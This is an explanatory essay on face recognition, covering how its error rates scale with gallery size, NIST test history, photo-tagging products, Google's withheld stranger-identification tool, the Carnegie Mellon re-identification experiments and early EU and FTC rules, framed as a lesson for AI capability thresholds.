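# Face recognition from photo tagging to identifying strangers, and what it teaches about AI capability thresholds

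## How face recognition errors are measured, and three meanings of "threshold"

Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Consumer products first used it as a convenience, to group an album's pictures of one person or suggest which friend to tag. As error rates fell and more named photos appeared online, the same technique became able to identify a stranger from a single picture. Companies that sold or withheld the technology, and legislators who wrote rules for it, had to judge when that change mattered. Developers of the most capable AI models now face a similar problem, because they have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability.

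A photo album that finds a user's sister among 300 friends can run the same comparison as a service that finds a stranger among 12 million people. They differ in how many faces they search, whether those faces have names attached, and how often the software gets it wrong. Error rates are the easiest of these to misread, because a rate low enough for comparing two faces can be far too high for comparing one face with a whole country.

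### From a picture to a score

Detection finds whether an image contains a face, and where. A camera that draws a box around each head does this without identifying anyone. Verification (1:1) checks whether two face images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) phrases this as the question "Are you who you claim to be?" Identification (1:N) compares one face, the probe, with those of N enrolled people, the gallery, to find out who it is. The person being searched for need not have claimed an identity or know about the search.

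The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes a system that detects a face, extracts its features, and then compares them with those of another face. Extraction turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that engineers also call an embedding or a feature vector. A good extractor produces similar templates for two photos of the same person, even if the lighting or haircut differs, and dissimilar templates for two different people. A comparator then computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates. The National Academies note that the comparison code is usually quite simple; nearly all of the difficulty is in making the template.

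Face recognition developers choose their own scales for similarity scores. Some use 0 to 1, and others use 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main independent tests of face recognition. The scores are not probabilities, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces match. A cut-off that suits one product is meaningless in another, and often in the next version of the same product.

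Templates are also small. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that the most accurate algorithm in that year's NIST test used 1,024 bytes per template. At that size, templates for 300 friends take up about 300 kilobytes, and templates for 12 million people take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The more accurate algorithms searched a million people in 4 to 500 milliseconds on server processors from around 2016. Storage and speed were therefore not much of a barrier to going from tagging friends to identifying strangers.

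A gallery holds templates plus whatever the operator has attached to them, which may be a name, a link to a profile, or only a time and place. One of NIST's example entries is an unknown person seen in London on a particular day. A match with that entry would connect two sightings of the same person without identifying them.

### False matches and misses

To turn scores into decisions, an operator picks a match threshold, and the system reports a match whenever a score is at or above it. The system can make a mistake by matching pictures of two different people or by failing to match two pictures of the same person.

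The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. NIST estimates it from many pairs of photos of different people. The people in each pair are of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, because telling a young man from an old woman would be too easy a test.

FMR describes single comparisons. Searches need their own measures:

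- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people *not* in the gallery that still return someone. Testers run probes of people they know to be absent, and count the searches in which any candidate reaches the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return them. Grother and colleagues count a software crash or a failure to find the face as a miss too.

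Each rate has its own denominator, so a test that includes only enrolled people cannot measure FPIR. Grother and colleagues criticise academic benchmarks for this limitation. In most real uses, some of the people searched for are not enrolled. For example, a first-time arrestee has no earlier mugshot, and a first-time applicant has no earlier driving licence. A cruise ship that has enrolled every passenger is a rare exception. A personal photo album comes fairly close to this, since most of the faces in it belong to people its owner knows. A street camera is at the opposite extreme, because few of the people who pass it are enrolled.

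(They also prefer to quote misses over hits, for a reason worth remembering when reading any vendor's figures. A fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks like nothing much, but the number of failures has doubled.)

Raising the match threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR, because the scores of true and false matches overlap. Ten years of ageing, a turned head or bad lighting can lower the score of a true match, and a false match with a lookalike can score high. Any threshold within the overlap therefore rejects some true matches and accepts some false ones.

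A strict threshold can make an algorithm miss many more people. In the 2018 test, one Microsoft algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million people and, with no threshold applied, failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When the testers set a threshold strict enough to hold FPIR to 0.001, or one false result per thousand searches for people not in the gallery, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches. In many of those searches, the right person still ranked first but scored below the threshold. Both figures are accurate, so an accuracy figure means very little without the threshold and gallery size.

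### A list for a reviewer, or an automatic alert

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings in an identification search: how many top matches to return, and the minimum score a match must reach. The search works very differently for the operator depending on which setting limits the results.

In a toy example from NIST, a search produces eight candidates, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. An investigator can ask for all eight regardless of score and compare the photographs by eye. Alternatively, the operator can set a threshold of 3.0, receive only the first candidate, and let the system act on it without human review. NIST calls the second arrangement "lights out". It excludes the second candidate, whose score is only 0.002 below the threshold.

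A search with no threshold always returns a ranked list of candidates, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. In that case all eight candidates are wrong, so FPIR is 1 by construction. This is tolerable only because a human reviewer is supposed to reject the wrong candidates, and Grother and colleagues warn that reviewers also make mistakes. The software cannot reject them itself, because a low score may result from either two different faces or a poor photograph.

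Review also takes time. An investigator can justify spending hours on the candidates for one photo from a bank robbery, but not for each of thousands of faces a day. Grother and colleagues describe a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has staff to review ten cases an hour. Working around the clock, the staff can review 240 cases a day, so the office might set its threshold to give an FPIR of 0.024. With more reviewers, it could accept a higher FPIR.

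### What a larger gallery does to the error rate

Consider a search for someone who is not in the gallery. To get it right, the system must correctly reject every one of the N people enrolled. It rejects any one of them with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent of each other, it rejects all N with probability (1 − FMR)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is what remains:

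FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, FPIR is very nearly N × FMR, so searches of a gallery ten times larger produce false results about ten times as often. N × FMR is also the average number of false candidates per search. Grother and colleagues call the measured version of that average "selectivity", and it matters separately from FPIR because it determines how many faces a reviewer has to look at.

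At an FMR of 0.001, or one false match per thousand comparisons, a search for an outsider in a gallery of 300 friends has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of correctly returning no one. The other 26% of these searches return a friend by mistake. This is tolerable in a photo album, because most of the faces do belong to friends and the owner can dismiss a wrong suggestion with a tap. If the same software searches a gallery of 12 million people at the same threshold, each search returns about 12,000 false candidates, with the right person, if present, somewhere among them.

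The table gives FPIR for three false match rates, with the average number of false candidates per search in brackets.

| FMR | 300 people | 12 million people | 1 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% (0.3) | about 100% (12,000) | about 100% (1 million) |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% (0.0003) | about 100% (12) | about 100% (1,000) |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00003% (0.0000003) | 1.2% (0.012) | 63% (1) |

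At a false match rate of one in a million, the system almost never mistakes an outsider for someone in the album. A search of the 12-million gallery still returns about 12 false candidates, which is too many for automatic alerts, but a patient person with some other information about the stranger could work through them. At one in a billion, only 1.2% of searches of that gallery return at least one false candidate, compared with 63% for a gallery of a billion people.

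To hold FPIR to 0.001, a system searching a gallery of 300 needs an FMR of about one in 300,000, while one searching a gallery of 12 million needs about one in 12 billion.

The number of false alarms depends on the number of searches as well as the size of the gallery. NIST imagines a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. FPIR is then one in 2,000, so if 10,000 people walk in each day, the casino should expect five false alarms daily. If the system also catches one real cheat that day, five of its six alerts are still wrong. False matches are much less of a problem in aircraft boarding, because nearly everyone at the gate is supposed to be in the gallery. When a stadium uses a watchlist, almost nobody scanned is in the gallery, and false matches harm bystanders.

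### Why real galleries depart from the formula

The formula assumes a single FMR, but a real system's FMR varies between demographic groups. NIST tested one commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000, and measured an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The chance of a false match in a search therefore depends on the make-up of the gallery as well as its size. In another of NIST's toy examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the system never confuses the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women are the minority of the gallery. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false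 positive rate, which means more misses because of the trade-off above.

Relatives also cause errors. The five algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested on twins almost always returned one identical twin as the best match for the other, and siblings, parents and children get higher similarity scores than unrelated people. An album full of family is therefore harder than one of 300 random strangers. Clerical mistakes inflate the error count too. If one person is in the gallery under two names, a correct match with the second record counts as a false positive.

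The formula also assumes that the N comparisons in a search are independent, which cannot be quite true because they all share the same probe. A face that resembles many others may produce many false candidates in one search, while most searches produce none. The average number of false candidates per search can still be N × FMR, but because they are concentrated in fewer searches, FPIR is lower than the formula predicts.

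The most serious exception is that some algorithms do not perform N separate comparisons at all. Some adjust each score in light of the other scores in the gallery. Others arrange the templates into a graph or index and search only part of it. NIST finds that for some algorithms FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, so testers have to measure the search directly and cannot extrapolate from pairs of photos. (One drawback of an index is that deleting a person from it may not be simple.)

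The formula therefore predicts the error rate of a particular product poorly. For software that does compare the probe with each person in turn, it gives a decent estimate of the order of magnitude, and the gap between 300 friends and 12 million strangers is more than four orders of magnitude.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

The match threshold is the similarity score at or above which a system reports a match. The system's operator sets the threshold and can change it in a minute without changing the underlying technology.

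The accuracy threshold is the error rate at which a particular use, such as naming strangers, becomes workable. It is not set by anyone but depends on the size of the gallery, the number of searches, how much staff time is available for review and how serious a mistake would be. The same algorithm can therefore be more than accurate enough for tagging friends but far too inaccurate for issuing alerts about people in a crowd without human review.

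A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. Frontier AI developers define these thresholds in their frontier safety policies, which are published rules for testing their most capable models and responding when one reaches a threshold.

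## 1993 to 2010: error rates that suited photo albums but not crowds

Between 1993 and 2010 the US government repeatedly tested how well software could match photographs of faces. The testers usually reported the false reject rate, which is how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001, where it wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of pictures of different people. For the best software, the false reject rate fell from about four in five to three in a thousand. People could use the software to sort holiday photos well before 2010, but police and airport officials who tried to pick wanted people out of a crowd with it gave up.

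| Milestone | False reject rate at an FMR of 0.001 | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | Pictures taken on different days, with eye positions supplied |
| 1997 | 54% | The same pictures, with no help |
| 2002 | 20% | Visa photos |
| 2006 | about 1% to 3% | Three sets of posed photos |
| 2010 | 0.3% | Visa photos from the same source as in 2002 |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, began the series, and NIST later took it over. The 79% for 1993 comes from a later reconstruction, although Jackson, in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, describes it as the score of the only algorithm tested that year. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2007), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results*, explain that researchers re-ran an early method called eigenfaces, which describes each face as a blend of standard patterns,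 and had to tell it where the eyes were. The 1997 software found the eyes by itself and worked on the same pictures, so the fall to 54% reflects better software. The 2002 test used different pictures, so some of the next fall may be due to easier photos.

NIST used the State Department's visa photos in its 2002, 2006 and 2010 tests, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports false reject rates of 20%, 2.6% and 0.3% for the best software in those years, close to a tenfold improvement every four years.

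### Why the 2006 test produced several error rates

Live Science's *Feds* reported the 2006 result as a fall from 20% to 1%. The 1% came from the easiest of three photo sets, which Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, describe in detail:

- The University of Notre Dame took portraits with a 6-megapixel camera under controlled lighting. The faces were large, with about 400 pixels between the eyes, and at most eight months separated two pictures of the same person. The best algorithms had a false reject rate of about 1%.
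- Sandia National Laboratory used a 4-megapixel camera, with up to 20 months between pictures. The best algorithm scored 2.1% to 2.3%.
- The State Department's visa photos had only 75 pixels between the eyes, in files of about 10 kilobytes, and up to three years separated the pictures. The best algorithm scored 2.4% to 2.7%, and four others scored around 5%.

(The ranges cover the middle half of the results when the testers split each set into smaller ones.)

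Only the visa photos had also been used in the 2002 test. From these, Phillips and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut errors by a factor of four to six. The rest of the improvement came from larger, more evenly lit photos and from software designed to use them. When one picture in each pair had uncontrolled lighting, the best false reject rates rose to 10–15%, even though everyone was still facing the camera.

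The visa photos were small but posed. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes cooperative people looking within ten degrees of straight ahead, usually with a neutral expression and a closed mouth, against a plain background. A consular official had checked each picture.

The 2006 testers also announced that the best algorithms were more accurate than people. They had shown 26 undergraduates 80 pairs of faces, for two seconds each, and asked how sure the students were that both faces belonged to the same person. One algorithm did better than the students and two did about as well. But the testers had chosen pairs that about half the algorithms got right, and the students knew none of the people in the pictures. Someone looking through their own album has a big advantage over those students because they already know most of the faces.

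A later experiment showed how much the choice of photos matters, even with the same camera and angle. In *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition Challenge Problem*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues sorted pairs of frontal pictures, taken indoors and outdoors within a year, into easy, average and hard sets. At an FMR of 0.001, a combination of three leading algorithms from 2006 matched 98% of the easy pairs, 80% of the average and 15% of the hard. The researchers had sorted the pairs using 2006 algorithms, so the hard set was hard for software by design, but people found the average and hard sets about equally difficult.

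After the 2010 test, Phillips asked in the slides *Face & Ocular Challenges (FOCS)* whether face recognition was solved, and answered, "Not for unconstrained environments". In another set of slides, *Next Challenge*, Phillips compared people with software and listed point-and-shoot cameras, and changes of pose in general, as "Not Measured". Family albums are full of such pictures, so the government figures do not give the error rate of album software, which was probably a good deal higher.

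### Tampa and Boston

In January 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, scanned spectators as they entered the Super Bowl and compared their faces with a file of known offenders. The system flagged 19 people, and the police arrested none of them. That summer they connected similar software to street cameras in Ybor City, Tampa's nightlife district. The American Civil Liberties Union later obtained the operators' logs. Over four days in July the operators had recorded 14 possible matches, all false, some of which matched a man with a woman. The police dropped the system in 2003, having made no arrests with it.

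Boston's Logan airport ran a more useful trial in 2002, because it knew whom the cameras should find. Airport employees posed as wanted people and walked past two competing systems. The systems detected them 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of 61%, and the airport decided not to install either.

These results are roughly what one would have expected from the 2002 government test, which included watch-list searches. The summary volume of *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* reports that, at an FPIR of 1%, the best system correctly identified 77% of the listed people when the list held 25 names and 69% when it held 300. With 3,000 names, the figure for the top three systems fell below 60%, according to Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003).

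In a stadium with 70,000 spectators, ten of whom are on a list of 300 wanted people, a system with those rates would find about seven of the ten and raise about 700 false alarms. Officers would have to check roughly a hundred innocent people for every wanted person they found.

Even this estimate is generous because it assumes visa-quality photos. When Phillips and colleagues compared indoor portraits with outdoor pictures from the same day, the best system matched only about half of them at an FMR of 1%. Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points for every year between the two pictures, and a police photograph may be many years old.

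### Why albums could tolerate the same errors

By the time NIST published its 2006 results, Google had bought Neven Vision, one of the companies with the best scores. Google then added face recognition to its Picasa photo service, in the online albums in 2008 and in the desktop program in 2009. Picasa grouped similar faces, and the user typed a name for each group. Apple's iPhoto added a feature called Faces in 2009. After the user named a person in one or more photos, iPhoto suggested more photos for the user to confirm or reject.

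Facebook announced Tag Suggestions in December 2010, although Verdict's *The Right to Be Untagged* dates the US launch to that summer. Facebook built the feature with technology from Face.com, an Israeli company that it later bought. When a user uploaded a photo, the software checked whether any of the user's friends appeared in it and suggested their names, but it did not tag anyone automatically.

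None of these products needed software that could pick a stranger out of a crowd. Suppose an album contains 1,000 faces, of which 900 belong to 30 people the owner has already named and 100 belong to passers-by. Suppose also that the software performs as well as the leading systems did on visa photos in 2002, with a false reject rate of 20% at an FMR of 0.001.

The gallery holds only 30 people, so a passer-by has about a 3% chance of resembling one of them closely enough to produce a match. The software names about 720 of the 900 familiar faces correctly and leaves most of the other 180 unnamed. It gives a wrong name to about eight faces (three passers-by and five of the familiar faces it failed to recognise). Correct names outnumber wrong ones by about 90 to one, whereas in the stadium false alarms outnumbered correct matches by about 100 to one.

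**The owner supplies several labelled photos of each person.** One photo may show somebody squinting or in shadow, but five are unlikely to share the same fault. Grother (2004) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* that combining scores from five images per person cut verification errors by about half. If that held here, the software would name about 810 of the 900 faces. In the 2010 test, every algorithm became more accurate when NIST enrolled all of a person's earlier pictures instead of one. Each name the album's owner confirms adds another labelled photo, so the suggestions can improve without any change to the algorithm.

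**An album provides context that helps identify the people in it.** Photos from one party show people with the same haircuts, in the same rooms, on the same day. In 2002 the best system matched 95% of indoor pictures taken on the same day, at a false match rate of 1%, compared with 90% of visa photos taken on different dates. The owner also remembers who was at the party, which may be enough to identify a blurred or half-hidden face. Facebook used the list of friends to narrow the search before comparing any faces, which excluded almost everyone on the site.

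**Mistakes in a photo album do almost no harm.** The owner can easily correct a wrong or missing name, so a low match threshold is reasonable. In 2002, two of the leading systems matched 82% of pairs at a false match rate of 0.001 and 90% at a rate of 0.01. At the looser setting, about 26 of the 100 passers-by would receive a wrong suggestion instead of three, which is little more than a nuisance in an album. In Tampa, an officer who trusted a false match might have stopped an innocent person in the street.

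Real snapshots are harder to recognise than visa photos, so the actual products must have done worse than this example. They could do much worse and still be useful, because an album feature that recognises only half the faces saves its owner half the typing. A security system with the same miss rate would miss half the wanted people. Software had therefore passed the accuracy threshold for sorting albums while it was still far short of the one for watching crowds.

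### The labelled faces that tagging left behind

Searching a large gallery was also becoming practical by 2010, provided that the photos were posed. In 2002, the best system ranked the right person first in 73% of searches of a gallery of 37,437 visa applicants. In 2010, the best algorithm that Grother and colleagues tested did so in 92% of searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people in criminal records, and it put the right person among its top 50 candidates in 97% of searches. An investigator with a good frontal photo who was willing to check 50 candidates could therefore expect to find the right record. However, everyone searched for in the test was already in the gallery, and a human examiner still had to confirm the result.

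Identifying a stranger from an ordinary snapshot would require both a large gallery of named faces and software that worked better on casual photos. Governments had such galleries in their visa and arrest records, and Facebook's users were now building another by tagging their friends.

According to Verdict, Facebook linked each tag to the tagged person's account, compared that person's tagged photos with each other, and stored a summary of what they had in common. This summary was in effect a template built from many pictures, with a real name and a social circle attached. Facebook then compared new uploads with the stored summaries. People could end up in the collection without posting any photos of themselves, because their friends tagged them. The feature was on by default, and anyone who wanted Facebook to delete their summary had to ask through a hard-to-find link.

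Facebook's labels covered a large part of its membership, while an iPhoto user's covered one household's pictures. In 2012 Senator Al Franken called the result the "world's largest privately-held database of face prints". By then European regulators were pressing Facebook to suspend the feature, and users in Illinois later sued over it.

Facebook designed the product to search the summaries only among a person's friends, but the same summaries could serve a search across every member. Outside companies were also interested in the tagged photos. In 2012 an Atlanta company called Redpepper was developing cameras that would use customers' tagged Facebook photos, with their permission, to recognise them as they entered shops and restaurants and offer them discounts.

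## 2011 to 2013: the first tests on strangers, and the first restraints

By 2011 Google had developed software that could search the web's named photos for a stranger's face, but did not release it. That summer three researchers showed that an outsider with commercial software and rented computing time could already name some strangers, at least within one city or on one campus. Over the next two years regulators and Google set the first limits on face recognition in consumer products, without tying any of them to an error rate.

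### What Google built and withheld

By 2010 Google was holding back a feature that would go beyond face recognition in Picasa's albums and let someone photograph a person and look them up on the web. It had just angered Gmail users with Buzz, a social network that made public the lists of people they emailed most. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, promised that anything Google did with face recognition would be "highly, highly planned, discussed and reviewed", according to IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*.

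In March 2011 Hartmut Neven, whose company had developed Picasa's face recognition, told CNN that Google could already link public photos on Facebook and Flickr to people's names, but that such projects had often stalled over how privacy advocates might react (*Google making app that would identify people's faces*, 2011). Women in particular worried that a man could photograph them in a bar and find out their address. Neven described a more cautious app that would recognise only people who had opted in, and said Google had to be far more conservative than a startup "that has nothing to lose".

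Google quickly dismissed the story as conjecture, according to Search Engine Land's *He Said/She Said Between Google & CNN On Face Recognition Story*, and CNN replied that the interview was on the record, with a Google press officer present, and that it had a recording to prove this. *Google Goggles Facial Recognition Possible, but Not Imminent* (Boulton, 2011) reports a milder denial from people familiar with Google's thinking. They said there was no separate app, but that Google was considering adding face recognition to Goggles, which searched the web for whatever its user photographed. The dispute was about whether a product was on its way, and Google did not deny having the technology.

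Schmidt, by then executive chairman, confirmed this at a conference on 31 May. "We built that technology, and we withheld it," he said. As far as he knew, Google had never withheld anything else it had built. According to CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011), the software would have let people add their own head shots to a database so that Goggles could recognise them.

Later that year Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota about a broader system that took pictures of a room and identified everyone in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of identifying a person who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures on the internet. Schmidt thought everyone had that many.

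These may have been two systems or two descriptions of the same system. The difference matters because a gallery collected from the web contains almost anyone with a Facebook account, not only volunteers who have agreed to be found. The 50% figure is also hard to interpret because Schmidt did not give the size of the gallery or say how often the system named the wrong person rather than no one.

Schmidt's reasons for holding back included misuse, since "an evil dictator could use that against you", and regulation. At a Google event in Britain in May, he said that popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals. The same item quotes him calling the technology's accuracy "very concerning". Newser's *Google* (2011) makes clear that he was worried because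 the software had become surprisingly accurate, not because it made too many mistakes. He also predicted that some other company would cross what he called the "creepy line", as small companies did later in the decade.

In July 2011 Google bought the face recognition company Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition (PittPatt). Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, took the purchase as a sign that Google did not care much about privacy after all. The purchase is weak evidence of that, because Google also needed face recognition for photo albums. It also took PittPatt's software off the market, a few days before a team at Carnegie Mellon University announced what they had done with the software.

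### Naming people on a dating site

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, fully describe three experiments they first presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2011. They limited themselves to public photos and software that others could also obtain.

For the first experiment they chose a popular dating site, whose members used pseudonyms but often posted real photos of themselves. They collected 5,818 profiles from one North American city, and PittPatt found a face in 4,959 of them. To build the gallery, they used a search engine to find 277,978 Facebook profiles that seemed to belong to people in the same city. They downloaded each person's name and main photo without logging in to Facebook. PittPatt found a face in only about 38% of the photos, which left a gallery of 110,984 faces.

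Four rented processor cores compared every dating-site face with every Facebook face, more than 500 million pairs, in about 15 hours. The researchers kept only the best match for each dating profile and recruited people to grade it on a five-point scale, from "definitely the same person" to "definitely not". At least five graders judged each pair. The researchers mixed in pairs with known answers and discarded the work of anyone who got one wrong.

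At least two-thirds of the graders rated the match definite or likely for 369 profiles, or 6.3% of the 5,818. A majority did so for 610, or 10.5%. Excluding profiles in which PittPatt found no face raises these shares to 7.4% and 12.3%.

The main weakness is that the researchers could not verify the matches, because the dating site's members had not given their names. The researchers relied on graders' opinions instead. Grading was also hard because PittPatt had picked the most similar of 110,984 faces for each profile, so when the right person was missing from the gallery, the graders saw the best lookalike from the city. The graders agreed only moderately, with a kappa score of 0.40, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some of the 610 matches are probably wrong.

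Other features of the experiment lowered the numbers. Some of the dating site's members were not in the gallery because they had no Facebook profile or the search missed it. The gallery held only main profile photos. The researchers also ignored the second-best and third-best candidates, one of whom may sometimes have been the right person.

The 10.5% is therefore not a hit rate in NIST's sense, because an unknown number of the people searched for were absent. The researchers also did not measure how often a search for an absent person produced a convincing false match. Still, the experiment suggests that with less than a day of computing, an outsider could put a plausible name to roughly one in ten of these pseudonymous people, though some of the names would be wrong.

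### Photographing people on a campus

The second experiment more closely resembled identifying a stranger in the street. On two weekdays, the researchers invited people passing through the foyer of a college building to sit at a laptop, and took three webcam pictures of each. While the participants filled in a questionnaire on another laptop, the software searched for matches to their pictures.

This gallery came from 27,371 Facebook profiles in the college's network. The researchers collected 262,130 images containing 353,234 faces. They could see only one picture in most profiles, but 3,765 profiles, about 14% of the total, had more. Those profiles averaged 64 pictures each and supplied more than 90% of the images.

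The researchers ran 93 sessions, each with a different person. Three graders then compared each participant's pictures with the ten best candidates from Facebook. All three agreed on a match for 29 participants (31.18%). A search took 2.9 seconds of computing on average.

The last page of the questionnaire also showed participants the best candidate matches, and 33.3% recognised themselves, although this live search used a smaller gallery. Their answers are better evidence than any grader's opinion, because people rarely mistake someone else for themselves. The graders' unanimous verdicts gave a similar result, which suggests that they were about right too.

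About a tenth of the participants said they did not belong to the college's Facebook network, so even perfect software could have found at most about 89% of them. But the participants sat still in front of a camera at close range, which strangers in the street seldom do. The software returned a list of candidates, and a person had to choose among them. For most of the people it failed to find, every face on the list was somebody else's, and the study did not test how often a user would have picked one of these wrong faces.

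Almost half of the participants believed that they had not made their main profile photo public, though Facebook had made all such photos public in 2009. One man told the researchers beforehand that his privacy settings would stop them from finding him, but they found him in a photo that a friend had uploaded.

### From a face to a Social Security number

The third experiment tested what else could be learned from a person's name. Acquisti and Gross had shown in 2009 that they could often predict part of an American's Social Security number from the person's date and place of birth. They now took those details from the Facebook profiles of people the software had identified on campus, and their interests as well. They invited 29 of these people to check the predictions, and 18 replied.

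About 75% of the predicted interests were right. The researchers predicted the first five digits of the Social Security number for three of the 18 people within two attempts, and for five within four attempts. Random guessing would have succeeded within two attempts 0.0028% of the time. The sample was very small, and the software had already identified all 18 people correctly, so the odds for an arbitrary passer-by would be much lower.

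The team also built an iPhone app that photographed a person and displayed a predicted name and Social Security number over the face. They demonstrated it at Black Hat but, like Google, did not release it.

### The distance from a campus to a country

In July 2012, Acquisti told a US Senate subcommittee why the method did not yet work for everyone in the country (*What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, 2012). On the same hardware, comparing one face with those of 280 million residents would take over four hours, and a gallery that large would contain many lookalikes. Poor light, beards and turned heads still made the software less accurate, and many people might have no suitable photo online. Acquisti called these obstacles "transient, not systemic" and thought that real-time recognition of strangers on a mass scale would probably be feasible within a few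 years.

The case was strongest for computing time and photos. In *Faces of Facebook*, a set of slides from the same year, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2012) projected that a national search would eventually take less than five minutes, or ten seconds on a larger cluster costing $60 an hour. They also sampled 1,906 images at random from Facebook's public directory and found exactly one face in 46% of them. They estimated that anyone could access about 330 million named faces, assuming Facebook had 800 million users and 90% of them used their real names.

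Lookalikes were a harder problem. A gallery of 280 million is about 800 times the size of the campus gallery, so at the same match threshold each search would return about 800 times as many false candidates. Acquisti pointed out that error rates had been halving about every two years. At that pace, false matches would take about 19 years to fall enough to offset the larger gallery. This estimate is rough, because the historical figures describe misses at a fixed false match rate. A national app within a few years would need much faster progress or some way to narrow the search. The team had narrowed the search in advance in both of its experiments, to one city in the first and one college in the second.

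Senator Al Franken asked how hard it would be to turn the experiment into an app for identifying strangers. Acquisti (2012) replied, in *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken*, that the costs were falling and others could repeat the work, though collecting the photos would take time. He had already told Sullivan, in *Your face*, that "that genie is already out of the bottle," dismissing Google's restraint as too late.

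Acquisti also argued in his testimony that companies' fear of customers' reactions limited consumer products more than the technology did. Google's decision fits that explanation. He did not expect the fear to last, because companies would compete fiercely for collections of named faces. He pointed to Facebook's habit of launching an intrusive feature, retreating after complaints and then bringing it back, and he doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

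### European regulators and Facebook's templates

Tag Suggestions compared faces only with those of a user's friends, so it did not identify strangers. European regulators objected to it anyway, because Facebook had made templates of people's faces without asking them first.

Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, demanded in October 2011 that Facebook get users' consent before turning on its face recognition feature. The company changed its procedure, but Caspar considered the change inadequate and prepared legal action, according to IAPP's *Caspar preparing legal remedy* (2011). Facebook maintained that the feature complied with European law.

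The Irish regulator mattered more, because Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada. Out-Law News' *Facebook agrees to delete facial recognition image 'templates'* describes how the regulator's position hardened. Its 2011 audit said only that Facebook should have handled the opt-out launch more appropriately, and Facebook promised to notify users up to three times. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded that social networks needed a person's informed consent before suggesting that person's name to others. Caspar reopened his investigation that August.

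In September Facebook conceded more than the Irish regulator had first recommended. It had already switched off Tag Suggestions for new users in the EU, and it agreed to delete existing users' templates by 15 October.

A site that needs consent to recognise faces cannot check whether the people in an uploaded photo have consented until it has recognised them. The Working Party said a site could process a face without consent to make that check, provided it deleted the resulting data immediately afterwards.

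Hamburg also verified the deletion. Facebook submitted extracts of its program code, and the Irish regulator confirmed the findings through its own investigation. Caspar withdrew the order against Facebook on 7 February 2013, according to *Facebook Gesichtserkennung* (2013), a notice in a German data protection journal. He warned that informed consent before any capture of biometric data was not negotiable.

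A consent rule applies as soon as a company makes a template, however accurate the software is and whomever it searches for. European regulators could therefore act without waiting for anyone to build a search for strangers. But the rule covered only Facebook's own templates. The Carnegie Mellon team never had access to those and had made its own from publicly downloadable photos, which were still available.

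Facebook kept its templates outside Europe. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), estimated that the company had one for at least 54% of the US population. EFF's *Game Over for Automatic Facebook Tag Suggestion in Europe* quotes the estimate, which counts all 170 million of Facebook's active US users. Facebook told Silicon Republic that it hoped to offer "this great tool" again in Europe once it had agreed on how to notify users.

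### The FTC and the stranger in the bar

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, held a workshop on face recognition in December 2011, and its staff published recommendations the following October. The FTC's *Facing Facts* (2012) was less strict than the European position on tagging friends. It recommended that social networks explain the feature clearly and let users turn it off and have their biometric data deleted, but it did not call for networks to ask users' permission first.

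The FTC said its staff wanted companies to get a person's active consent before using their image or biometric data differently from how the company had said it would when it collected that data. The staff also wanted companies to get active consent before identifying a person in an anonymous image to someone who could not otherwise have identified them.

The second recommendation covers the use that Google had withheld and the Carnegie Mellon team had tested. Whether it applies depends on purpose, and in particular on who learns the name, however accurate the software is. It doesn't cover an app that reminds its user of an old friend's name, because the user could have identified the friend anyway. But if the same app names a woman the user has just seen in a bar, the company should already have her permission.

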